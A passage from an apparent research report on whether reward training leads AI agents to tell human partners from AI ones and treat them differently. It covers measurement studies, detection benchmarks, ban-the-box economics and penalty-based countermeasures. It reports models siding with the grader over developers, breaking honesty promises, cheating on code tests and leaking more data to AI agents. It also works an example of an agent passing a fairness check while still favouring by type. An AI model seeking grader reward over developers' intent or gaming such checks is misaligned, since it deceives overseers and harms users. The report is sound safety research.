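When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader earns the same reward as one that follows the developers, so the covariance is zero. It becomes positive when the two disagree. Suppose 10% of a model's responses follow the grader and the rest follow the developers, and a response earns 1 if it meets the grader's criteria and 0 otherwise. If the grader and the developers disagree in 2% of tasks, the share of responses that follow the grader initially grows at a rate of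 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0018. If they disagree in 20% of tasks, the rate is ten times as high.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure whose preferences a model follows. The researchers further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, then compared how the copies behaved. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other read the reverse. The researchers did not state these preferences in the prompt because a capable model may not believe them there, or may recognize a test and give the answer it expects the tester to want.

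They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the job. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

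The researchers ran 14 coding tests in which different parties had conflicting but harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, although the strength of this trend varied between tests. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. Training had made the model more attentive only to the party whose opinion determined its reward, and the recurrent networks in Lambrechts's study were similarly selective.

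The effect was larger after training that rewarded cheating outright. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests of its code. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behavior by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a course project that repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this stage of training. The effect did not replicate. This result is consistent with the fourth premise being true of some training runs and not others, perhaps depending on the tasks, the length of training and how often the grader and the developers disagree. It does not refute the o3 result, because the project was small and used a different model.

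### More tasks, broader distinctions

Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely more on the grader's preferences, because following them scores well across many environments. By the same reasoning, varied training could favor a general skill at recognizing partners over a separate rule for each task. Such arguments are mostly qualitative so far. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, could help test these arguments because it introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common during training.

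Training on a variety of tasks could lead an agent to infer partner types, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent can learn a narrow rule for a single task, such as "confirm a booking if the request has a spelling mistake", from 500 episodes of that task. Learning to recognize people in general takes 5,000 episodes, which can come from any of the tasks. An agent that trains on one task learns the narrow rule first and may then gain nothing more from the general skill. An agent that divides its time equally among N tasks needs 500N episodes to learn all the narrow rules, so with more than ten tasks it learns to recognize people first.

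The agent can carry its skill at recognizing types of people from one task to another, as long as people reveal their type through similar signs in each. It still has to learn how to respond task by task, because the best way to treat the same person may be to confirm in one task, negotiate harder in another and wait in a third. If every task had its own signs, the agent could not combine what it learned across the 5,000 episodes and would learn only narrow rules.

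Unlike the corridor robot, a language model that trains on thousands of tasks with both people and AI systems can make good use of a concept of a person. It may not need 5,000 episodes, since it was already trained on a great deal of text by and about both before reinforcement learning began.

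## Tests of whether language models act on who they are dealing with

If a finished language model treats people and AI systems differently, it may have learned to do so from reward, from distinctions that people make in the text it was trained on before reinforcement learning, or from both. Tests of finished models can show whether a model can tell who its partner is and whether it acts on that, but not whether reward caused the difference in treatment.

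Most of these tests also examine recognition and action separately. Researchers test recognition by asking a model outright who is human, but when they test action, they usually tell the model who its partner is. An agent that infers partner types for reward has to recognize its partner's type and act on it without being asked to do either.

### Telling people from models in a conversation

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 557 pairs of text conversations. In each pair, a person questioned a human in one conversation and an AI system in the other, and the judge had to pick the conversation with the human. The original questioners were right 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 76%, while several older or smaller models did no better than guessing. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how likely a language model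 would be to produce the same words, did best, at 89%.

In some conversations, the AI system had instructions to play an introverted, nerdy student. Opus was right 96% of the time without this persona and 59% of the time with it. The human questioners' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%, so they usually mistook the AI student for the human. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It was least accurate on Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which it detected only 59% of the time. Opus and GPT-5.5 detected Eliza every time.

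Choosing between two conversations is easier than judging one, and an agent usually has only one partner in front of it. GPTZero labeled single conversations correctly 77% of the time. For the other judges, we can estimate the drop by assuming that the strength of the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for humans and AI systems. An accuracy of P on pairs then corresponds to an accuracy on single conversations of

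Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Opus's 78% becomes about 71%, and its 59% becomes about 56%. In the confirmation example, a signal needs an accuracy above 62.5% to be worth anything. Opus's judgment would therefore be worth about 0.33 per request, out of a possible 1.5, but nothing if all the AI systems played the student.

The questioners were trying to expose the AI, so ordinary conversations may contain fewer clues. Opus and GPT-5.5 are also newer than the AI systems they judged and may have seen those systems' writing in training. But neither was trained for this task. Hager and colleagues trained a small language model on labeled conversations, and it reached 78%, about the same as Opus. Reward that depends on responding to the partner's type would work a little like those labels, so tests of untrained judges probably understate what an agent could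 learn.

Longer conversations did not steadily help, possibly because later messages repeat the clues in earlier ones. But there were few very long conversations, and the mix of AI systems varied with length.

In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), language models were much worse than people at spotting AI players posing as humans. The models read recorded games in which schoolchildren had tried to do the same. They did better than chance, but many hardly beat a rule that always answers "human".

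### Recognizing a copy of itself

An agent could also learn that its partner is an AI by recognizing a copy of itself. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had nine models question an unknown partner. Half the time the partner was a copy of the questioner, and half the time it was a different model told to imitate the questioner. Over 2,160 conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified whether its partner was a copy 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 77%, GPT-5.4 55% and Mistral Large 45%.

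More turns helped the strong questioners. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% with three or more. A small model, Ministral 8B, failed to detect Gemini no matter how many turns it had. Most questioners asked about identity or style, and many also posed problems in mathematics, logic or science. When Mitropolsky and colleagues forbade questions about identity and style, most of the results they rechecked held up, although some of Opus's results changed.

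In another version, the imitator could first talk to a copy of its target. Gemini's imitation of Opus had been easy to detect but became practically undetectable, although in some other pairs talking to the copy first produced a caricature that was easier to spot. Mitropolsky and colleagues also describe an agent whose copies all store the same password and ask each other for it. No outsider can pass as a copy unless it gets to question one beforehand. This is much like Robson's secret handshake, which also works only until an outsider learns the signal.

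*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models could often identify which model family their partner belonged to, and that they were best at identifying their own. This skill is somewhat broader than recognizing one's own copies, which is narrower than telling humans from AI systems.

### Simulated users

Developers often use language models to simulate a product's users, so telling simulated users from real ones is a demanding test of recognition. Researchers report how many percentage points a judge's accuracy is from the 50% expected from guessing, so a perfect imitation scores 0 and one the judge always detects scores 50.

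In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge to compare simulated users with 107 real ones. The simulated users were too wordy and too polite. In math tutoring, their messages averaged 88 words, compared with 16 for real users. When the researchers gave the simulator a profile of a real user's habits, the average fell to 24 words and GPT-4o was less able to tell simulated users from real ones.

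But style is only part of the difference. *MIMESIS* (2026) applied the same test to newer simulators. Claude Opus 5 matched the writing style of real users best, but a much smaller model trained to simulate users was harder to detect. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tested simulated users of coding assistants, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) trained a linear classifier on numerical summaries of user behavior.

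Two other studies used human judges. For *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated coding sessions. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) showed annotators pairs of customer-service conversations and asked which one had the real customer.

| Simulated users | Judge | Points from chance |
|---|---|---|
| General models as customers (Chen and colleagues) | People | Over 48 |
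| TRACER after its first training stage (Chen and colleagues) | People | 11.8 |
| TRACER after both stages (Chen and colleagues) | People | 0.5 |
| Coding users (*SWE-Together*) | People | 4 |
| Coding users told only their goal (*SWE-WhatIf*) | GPT-6 Luna | 42.2 for single replies, 44.4 for whole sessions |
| Claude Opus 5 (*MIMESIS*) | Automated | 42.3 |
| Best trained simulator (*MIMESIS*) | Automated | 38.7 |
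| Range over many simulators (*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap*) | Linear classifier | 40.9 to 49.6 |

TRACER was trained first on real customers' messages, and then with a reward for simulated conversations that followed a similar course to real ones and ended the same way. After this training, annotators did no better than chance at telling it from real customers. They spotted the general models almost every time, so poor judgment alone doesn't explain the result. Still, their failure with TRACER doesn't show that a machine would fail too. Annotators could barely tell the coding users in *SWE-Together* from real ones, yet *SWE-WhatIf* found that these simulated users tended to reply passively throughout a session. An agent in training could learn to use such a pattern.

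The general models also behaved differently from real customers. About 51% of real customers left their contact details, compared with 6% to 80% of simulated customers, depending on the model. TRACER's rate was 50.5%. A better imitation removes type signals along with some of the differences in behavior that made those signals worth using.

### What models do when they know

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a number-guessing game in which the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The prompt described the opponents as humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you". Twenty-one of the models clearly changed their guesses depending on the opponent, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, showed no clear difference or an inconsistent one.

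These guesses are close to best responses if humans average about 29, as students did against each other in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study, and AI opponents mostly choose zero. Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but a model could produce it just by expecting humans and AI systems to play differently. The prompt also asked the model how it would play "considering" its opponents, which was a cue to use the label.

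In other tests, models treat partners differently for no apparent gain. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 language model agents into two groups. An agent then divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, which ranged from favoring the first recipient to favoring the second. When the recipients came from different groups, agents favored the one from their own. This happened with three different payoff tables, which varied in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained.

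When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the favoritism disappeared and choices moved back toward the middle. The favoritism could return when agents doubted that the others were human. In this task, then, an agent that is unsure whether others are human may treat people worse than one that knows.

Wang and colleagues think the agents absorbed the favoritism from human text, where group loyalty is common, and that a learned norm about treating humans fairly restrains it. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but it is at least as plausible as one based on reward, because nothing in the task rewarded agents for favoring their own group or for stopping when the others were human.

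### Disclosing personal data to people and agents

In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) came closer to isolating the partner's type. They gave four models fictional medical, financial, legal and company records, a policy on handling the data, and a request for information. One sentence described the recipient as either a human user of a secure portal or an automated AI agent. The researchers also varied the output format but kept the rest of the prompt the same.

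| Recipient | Replies in plain text that leaked personal data | Replies in a structured data format that leaked personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

The models leaked more to AI agents, but only in plain text. All the rates are high because the researchers designed the requests to be hard to handle safely. With less adversarial requests, 12% of replies leaked. Some rates were already too high to rise much. Leaks rose from 59% to 83% for medical records, but only from 96% to 99% for legal ones.

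A follow-up test raises the possibility that GPT-4o was responding to a technical setting rather than to an AI. El Yagoubi and colleagues added a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data pipeline. GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 items to the ordinary human, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the AI agent. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between the engineer and the agent was not. Llama 3.3 had the largest increase in the main test, from 68% to 91%, but a controlled follow-up found no significant effect for it.

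The researchers suggest that safety training taught the models to be careful with people's requests because human raters penalized leaks in conversations between people and models. If so, reward contributed to the difference, but not through the mechanism in this argument. A model could be less careful with AI agents because its training never included them, even if it was never rewarded for telling them apart from people.

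### Copies and similar partners

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models cooperate more with themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% and was split equally. The researchers told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself.

Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player, so contributing loses points in a single round. Over many rounds, though, the partner may reciprocate. If the partner responds to each extra point by contributing m more in the next round, the player gets another 0.8m back and gains overall when m is above 0.25. A selfish player should therefore contribute more when playing with a copy if it expects copies to reciprocate more than other agents do.

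In the first experiment, three of the four models did roughly this when told to maximize their own points. But when told to serve the common good, they usually contributed less to a supposed copy. The effects reached about 4 points out of 10, but they largely canceled out. GPT-4o's average contribution changed by between −2.3 and +3.0 points, depending on the two players' instructions, but the change averaged only 0.3 points across all nine combinations.

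The effects were much smaller when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models who they were playing. When four actual copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together, the model contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it was told that the others were copies. In all three experiments, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The results show that a partner's identity can matter, but they don't show how models would treat people, because no model was told it was playing a human.

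Defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma earns more whatever the partner does, so this report has treated it as a game in which the partner's type cannot matter. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that many models play it differently if they believe their partner resembles them. The researchers told nine models how similar the two players were, using a score from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but never at 100%, and GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score.

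In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as best for themselves. Some treated the score as the probability p that the partner would make the same choice. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 3 each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and when only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. If the partner defects whenever it doesn't make the same choice, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when p is above 1/3. If the partner instead makes the opposite choice in those cases, defecting earns p + 5(1 − p) on average, so cooperating is better only when p is above 5/7.

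This reasoning is controversial because neither player's choice causes the other's. It holds under evidential decision theory, where a player's own choice is evidence about what a similar partner will do, but not under causal decision theory, where defecting is the better choice at any p. Whether training rewards this reasoning depends on the training method, as with the secret handshake.

The models responded in much the same way whatever the similarity score measured, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An agent that had learned from reward to respond to similarity should also have learned to ignore uninformative scores, at least if it had encountered them in training.

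### Users the model recognizes

An assistant can also respond to who a particular user is. In an August 2026 study of what they call user awareness, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through details a coding assistant might ordinarily see, such as an email address, a folder name and a short note about the user's job. The identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The unknown people and the ordinary Americans were invented.

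The models then did tasks for which the user's identity should not matter. They predicted how they would act in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful. When the user was a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average differences are small but highly statistically significant.

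The effects for some individuals were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat those from the linguist Emily Bender that way. These figures describe how models react to a name and are not evidence about the people themselves.

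Such effects are hard to see in averages. A change of 5 points for one person in 70 moves the group's average by only 0.07, and effects in opposite directions cancel, as the two changes in suspicion partly do. The effects are easier to see in the spread within a group. After correcting for sampling noise, Zhong and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of suspicion was 1.0 points among ordinary users and 3.7 among well-known people in AI.

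A comparison of human and AI partners can fail in the same way. An agent may treat the two types identically on average even if it treats some people better than AI systems and others worse, or favors humans in one task and AI systems in another. A blind policy must treat both types alike in every task situation, so equal averages do not show that a policy is blind.

Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the test on 24 models from six families, with Askell as the famous user. Of these, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. A full test of another model, GLM-5.2, found similar average effects, but the people ranked differently by size of effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th of 280, so testing only one person can miss most of how a model responds to names.

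In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 cases (0.84%). The researchers could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions. But Claude's loss of confidence with Askell was about as large when they turned reasoning off, so the effect does not depend on the model writing down whom it is talking to.

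Among the 24 models, older ones mentioned the user more often. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore becoming a less reliable way to tell whether it responds to a user's identity.

All of these users were supposed to be human, so the study is only indirect evidence about how models treat human versus AI partners. It does show that a model can respond to a user's identity without being told to.

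### Whether reward is the cause

If reward taught models to distinguish partners, they should do so mainly where it increases their reward. The number-guessing results fit this prediction. But published accounts of the game describe how people tend to guess and explain why zero is the equilibrium, so a model trained only on text could make the same guesses.

The favoritism between groups and the reactions to famous names fit the prediction less well, because neither gave the model any evident benefit in the test. Reward could still have contributed, either through hitchhiking or because a distinction that once increased reward can persist in tasks where it doesn't. Zhong and colleagues think the reactions to names are almost certainly an unintended result of training, but they don't know which part of training produced them.

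Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would help show whether this training made it treat partners differently. Any difference already present beforehand cannot come from the training's rewards. The study of OpenAI's o3 made this comparison for graders, and the experiments with chatbots trained on user approval showed directly that reward can teach a model to treat users differently. None of the tests of finished models makes this comparison for human and AI partners.

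A training experiment could also reward behavior that contradicts what the model has read. In the number-guessing game, a designer could have the AI opponents guess 50 and the human opponents guess zero. Against nine opponents who all guess 50, a guess of zero loses and a guess of 20 wins. A model that only repeats what it has read would keep guessing zero against AI systems and about 20 against people. If reward can teach a model to respond to partner types, it should learn to guess about 20 against AI systems and zero against people.

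## What happens when identity is withheld or its use is penalized

A designer can hide a partner's identity from an agent, but the agent can still guess it from whatever information remains. Some of the best evidence of such guessing comes from employers in the United States, where many states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws. These laws remove the question about criminal convictions from job applications but usually let employers check later, for instance after an interview or a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped the laws would help black men in particular, who are more likely than other people to have a criminal record.

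### Employers who could no longer ask

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted a ban-the-box law. Each pair of applications had one distinctly black name and one distinctly white name, and a random share of the applicants had a felony conviction. Some employers had never asked about convictions, so Agan and Starr could use them to subtract changes unrelated to the law.

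Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants who had none. Before a law made these employers remove the question, their white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. Afterward, the gap grew to 43%.

Employers therefore seem to have guessed at applicants' records from their race, but they guessed badly. In an earlier version of the study, Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), employers that asked about records called back about 13.6% of applicants without a conviction and 8.4% of those with one. Suppose employers that can't see records call back each racial group at the average of these two rates, weighted by how common they think records are in that group. They would have to believe that about two-thirds of the black applicants and none of the white applicants had a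 conviction to produce a gap of 43%, including the 7% that already existed. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of black Americans and 6% of other Americans have one. They conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of a real difference.

The later background check did not remove the incentive to guess, because an employer who expects to reject someone after the check would rather not spend time interviewing them. Neither a one-year gap in employment nor an equivalency certificate in place of a high school diploma made a significant difference to callbacks, though employers could have used either as a clue.

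*The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) measures employment rather than callbacks. It uses a monthly government survey from 2004 to 2014 and differences in when places adopted ban-the-box laws. Among black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws reduced the share with a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. For Hispanic men of the same age and education, the drop was 2.3 points, but only marginally significant. The effects were smaller where the group made up more of the population and when unemployment was low. Employers in those conditions would have more trouble filling jobs if they turned away a whole group.

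Later studies cast doubt on the employment result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* corrects errors in how Doleac and Hansen coded the laws. The estimate from the survey they used stayed about the same, but a much larger survey showed no detectable effect. The two results differed by more than chance would explain. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis of the first survey to 2019 and found no consistent effect on any group of men without a college degree. They traced the earlier drop mainly to laws that covered only state employees, who seem too few to account for it, and suggested that the drop may be spurious. Rose found that Seattle's law did not help people with criminal records get jobs, using data precise enough to detect a change of one percentage point.

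The experiment gives stronger evidence on whether employers guess, because Agan and Starr controlled everything that employers saw. It is unsettled whether the guessing changed who got jobs. Kaestner and Wang point out that employers can easily check criminal records early in secret, and that 21% of businesses around Minneapolis still had the question on their forms in 2016 despite the law.

Applying these findings to AI agents is an inference in which partner type replaces the criminal record and clues such as wording replace race. Training would probably make an agent's guesses more accurate than the employers' were. Employers seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, whereas an agent that still tries both actions gets a reward that reflects how useful each clue is. But even accurate guesses harm individuals who are unusual for their type. According to Doleac and Hansen,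 the callback rate for black applicants after the law was between the earlier rates for those with and without records, so applicants with records gained and those without lost. If an agent has to guess its partner's type from wording, it quickly does the wrong job for a person who writes like a machine, and it makes an AI system that writes casually wait for an unnecessary confirmation.

### Why deleting a field is not enough

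Machine learning researchers call removing a protected attribute, such as sex or race, "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as ineffective because other inputs encode the same information. For example, the name on a résumé or a person's browsing history can reveal their sex. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to the attribute, from complex proxies, which are features linked to it only in combination.

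Complex proxies are hard to remove by inspecting features one at a time. Suppose 25 features of a request each point to the sender's true type 60% of the time, independently of one another. Each is a weak proxy on its own, but a majority vote among them is right 85% of the time. In the confirmation example, where the agent either acts at once or first confirms the details, one such feature was worth nothing and two were worth 0.14 per request. So even if a designer deleted 23 of the 25, the agent could still gain by guessing the sender's type.

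Deleting the attribute can work when little else reveals it. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that deletion outperformed explicit fairness rules on simulated loan applications. One possible explanation in the paper is that the simulated attributes were less closely tied to the other features than they are in real lending.

Hiding a partner's identity label can also make an agent rely more on the partner's behavior. This happened with Weis and colleagues' learning agents, which cooperated with each other only when they did not know whom they faced.

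### Off-belief learning

Another approach is to change how an agent learns from its partner's behavior. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) did this in *Off-Belief Learning* to build agents that could work with unfamiliar partners. Agents that train only with copies of themselves often develop private conventions that fail with anyone else.

"Off-Belief Learning" describes a test game in which Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also quit for a small reward. Agents trained with copies of themselves use the bulb as a code, but half of them settle on "on means dog" and half on "on means cat". When these agents are paired at random, they earn 10 half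 the time and lose 10 the other half. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier and earn 5 with any partner trained the same way.

At each step, the method has the agent assume that a fixed policy, π₀, chose all past actions and that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. If π₀ picks actions at random, a past action reveals nothing about what the partner knew. Bob then has no reason to infer anything from the light bulb, but he can still use what he sees once the barrier is gone.

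To train such an agent, Hu and colleagues first fit a network that estimates the hidden part of the game as if π₀ had produced the history. When the agent chooses an action, the training program draws a hidden state from these estimates, applies the action there and simulates the partner's reply under the current version of π₁. The agent learns from the simulated reward instead of the reward in the real game. Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one solution for a given π₀, so agents trained separately should end up with the same policy.

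The idea extends to human and AI partner types, though they did not study these. In the corridor, a robot trained this way would treat its partner's last swerve as random and would have no reason to copy it. It would still respond to clues other than actions, such as a badge, so the method blocks only one of the ways the robot can infer its partner's type.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give a limited number of hints. They repeated the method in levels. A level 1 player treats past actions as random, a level 2 player interprets them as the choices of a level 1 player, and so on. The table gives average scores for two players, out of a maximum of 25. Other-Play is an earlier method for working with strangers. Rank Bot and Color Bot rely on different hint conventions, and Clone Bot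 learned from records of human games.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained copies | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

Level 1 scores about 3.2 points less than level 4, both with itself and with Clone Bot, because it infers nothing from its partner's actions. Level 4 draws conclusions about the cards from its partner's hints, but it interprets every partner as following the same policy and does not adapt during a game. Since both levels ignore the partner's type, the gap between them does not measure the effect of ignoring it.

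If Rank Bot and Color Bot are equally common partners, an agent that always plays level 4 averages 18.1 points, and no other agent in the study does noticeably better. An agent that knew its partner's type from the start could play Other-Play with Rank Bot and level 4 with Color Bot, and would average 22.3, about 4 points more. Off-belief learning makes an agent a better partner for strangers in general, but it does not capture this gain. A training method that pursued reward more directly could find it.

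### Representations that carry no type information

A designer can also try to remove the partner's type from the agent's internal features. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the type from those features, and the agent is penalized when the predictions are correct. Researchers in fair machine learning use this method to keep attributes such as sex out of a model's decisions.

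Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors this must cause. Translated to partners, let b be the share of one type's requests for which acting at once is the right choice. If the agent's actions are statistically independent of type, its error rates must satisfy

error with humans + error with AI systems ≥ |b_human − b_AI|.

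If acting at once is right for a share b of one type's requests and the agent does it for a share r, the agent is wrong on at least |b − r| of them. Under independence, r is the same for both types, so the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the two values of b. If acting at once is right for every AI request and 30% of human ones, the error rates add up to at least 70 percentage points, however good the agent is. If the two shares are equal, the minimum is zero. If the designer lets the agent act at once more often with one type, the minimum falls by the size of the difference allowed.

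Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from the 1994 US census whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. Without a penalty, the network was wrong 15.7% of the time, and the share of people it predicted to have a high income was 18.9 percentage points higher for men than for women. With a moderate penalty, this gap fell to 3.2 points and the error rose only to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as large reduced the gap only to 2.8 points and raised the error to 20.1%.

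Much of the gap could be removed with little increase in error, but removing the last part increased error much more. The theorem does not explain this last increase, because its limit barely changed between the two penalties. The network probably lost useful information along with information about sex.

Requiring an agent's decisions to be independent of partner type is also stricter than requiring the agent to be blind to type. An agent that judges requests only by their completeness score is blind to type, but it will act immediately more often with AI systems because their scores are usually higher. An adversary can then guess the type from the agent's decisions, so the agent is penalized for doing the task correctly. A designer who wants only equal treatment of equal requests should penalize the information that decisions give about type beyond what the task situation already gives.

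The designer needs to know the true types to apply such a penalty. This is easy with simulated partners, but the designer may have to guess the types of real users. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that decisions can be independent of the best guess about an attribute and still depend on the attribute itself. To see how an agent could benefit from this, suppose requests come in four equally common styles, and the designer labels each one with its more likely type.

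| Style | Share from AI systems | Designer's label | Reward for acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | AI | 9.6 |
| B | 55% | AI | 6.4 |
| C | 45% | Human | 5.6 |
| D | 5% | Human | 2.4 |

Confirming earns 7 with any style. If the agent must act at once equally often under both labels, its best policy is to act at once with styles A and C and confirm with the rest. It then passes the test by acting at once on half the requests under each label, but it acts at once with 70% of the real AI systems and 30% of the real humans. It also earns 0.3 more per request than a blind agent. Maximizing reward therefore makes the agent's behavior depend on type in a way that the guessed labels don't reveal.

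Zhao and Gordon note that an adversary of limited capacity can enforce independence only approximately. An agent could keep information about type in a form that this adversary cannot detect but the rest of the agent can use. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) describes the usual audit, which trains a new classifier on a model's features, as in the ForkWorld test. Such an audit can catch what the adversary missed, but if the classifier is weak, finding nothing is little evidence that the information is gone.

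### How high a price makes an agent blind

Suppose a designer knows the true types and penalizes the agent directly for using them. The penalty is λ times the mutual information between the agent's actions and its partner's type, which measures how much an observer learns about the type, on average, by seeing the action. If two types are equally common and the agent's actions fully reveal which one it faces, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, the same amount gained by learning the result of a fair coin flip.

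Economists study this problem as rational inattention, usually to describe people with limited attention. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay penalize a decision-maker for the information in the signals it receives. They show that under the best strategy, the decision-maker takes each action under only one belief, because learning a distinction without acting on it would add to the penalty without improving the choice. Penalizing the information in signals therefore has the same result as penalizing the information that actions reveal.

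In the confirmation example, acting at once yields 3 more reward than confirming when the partner is an AI system and 5 less when the partner is a person. Perfect knowledge of the partner's type requires 0.693 nats of information and raises the average reward from 7 to 8.5, a gain of 1.5/0.693, or about 2.16, per nat. The agent ignores type entirely only when the penalty per nat is more than three times that gain.

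To see why, start from an agent that always confirms, and let it act at once on a tiny share ε of requests, of which a fraction q come from AI systems. On each of these requests, its reward changes on average by

3q − 5(1 − q) = 8q − 5.

An observer who sees the agent act at once revises the probability of an AI from one half to q. The information in this revision is

D(q) = ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

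When the agent confirms, the observer learns an amount proportional to ε², which is negligible for small ε. The agent therefore loses about λεD(q) to the penalty and gains ε(8q − 5) in reward. It does better by giving up blindness if 8q − 5 is greater than λD(q) for at least one q it can achieve.

The most profitable q satisfies q/(1 − q) = e^(8/λ). Substituting this into the comparison gives the condition for always confirming to be the best policy:

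½e^(3/λ) + ½e^(−5/λ) ≤ 1.

This holds when λ is at least about 7.66. At that value, the best q is 0.74, and each request on which the agent acts at once adds 0.92 to its reward and reveals 0.12 nats, a gain of 7.66 per nat. Larger departures from blindness gain less per nat, so they can't benefit the agent if the first small one doesn't. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) gives general conditions that determine which actions such a decision-maker never takes.

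The next table shows the best policy at several prices.

| Price per nat | Acts at once with AI systems | Acts at once with people | Average reward before the charge | Information used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 8.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.6% | 8.41 | 0.572 |
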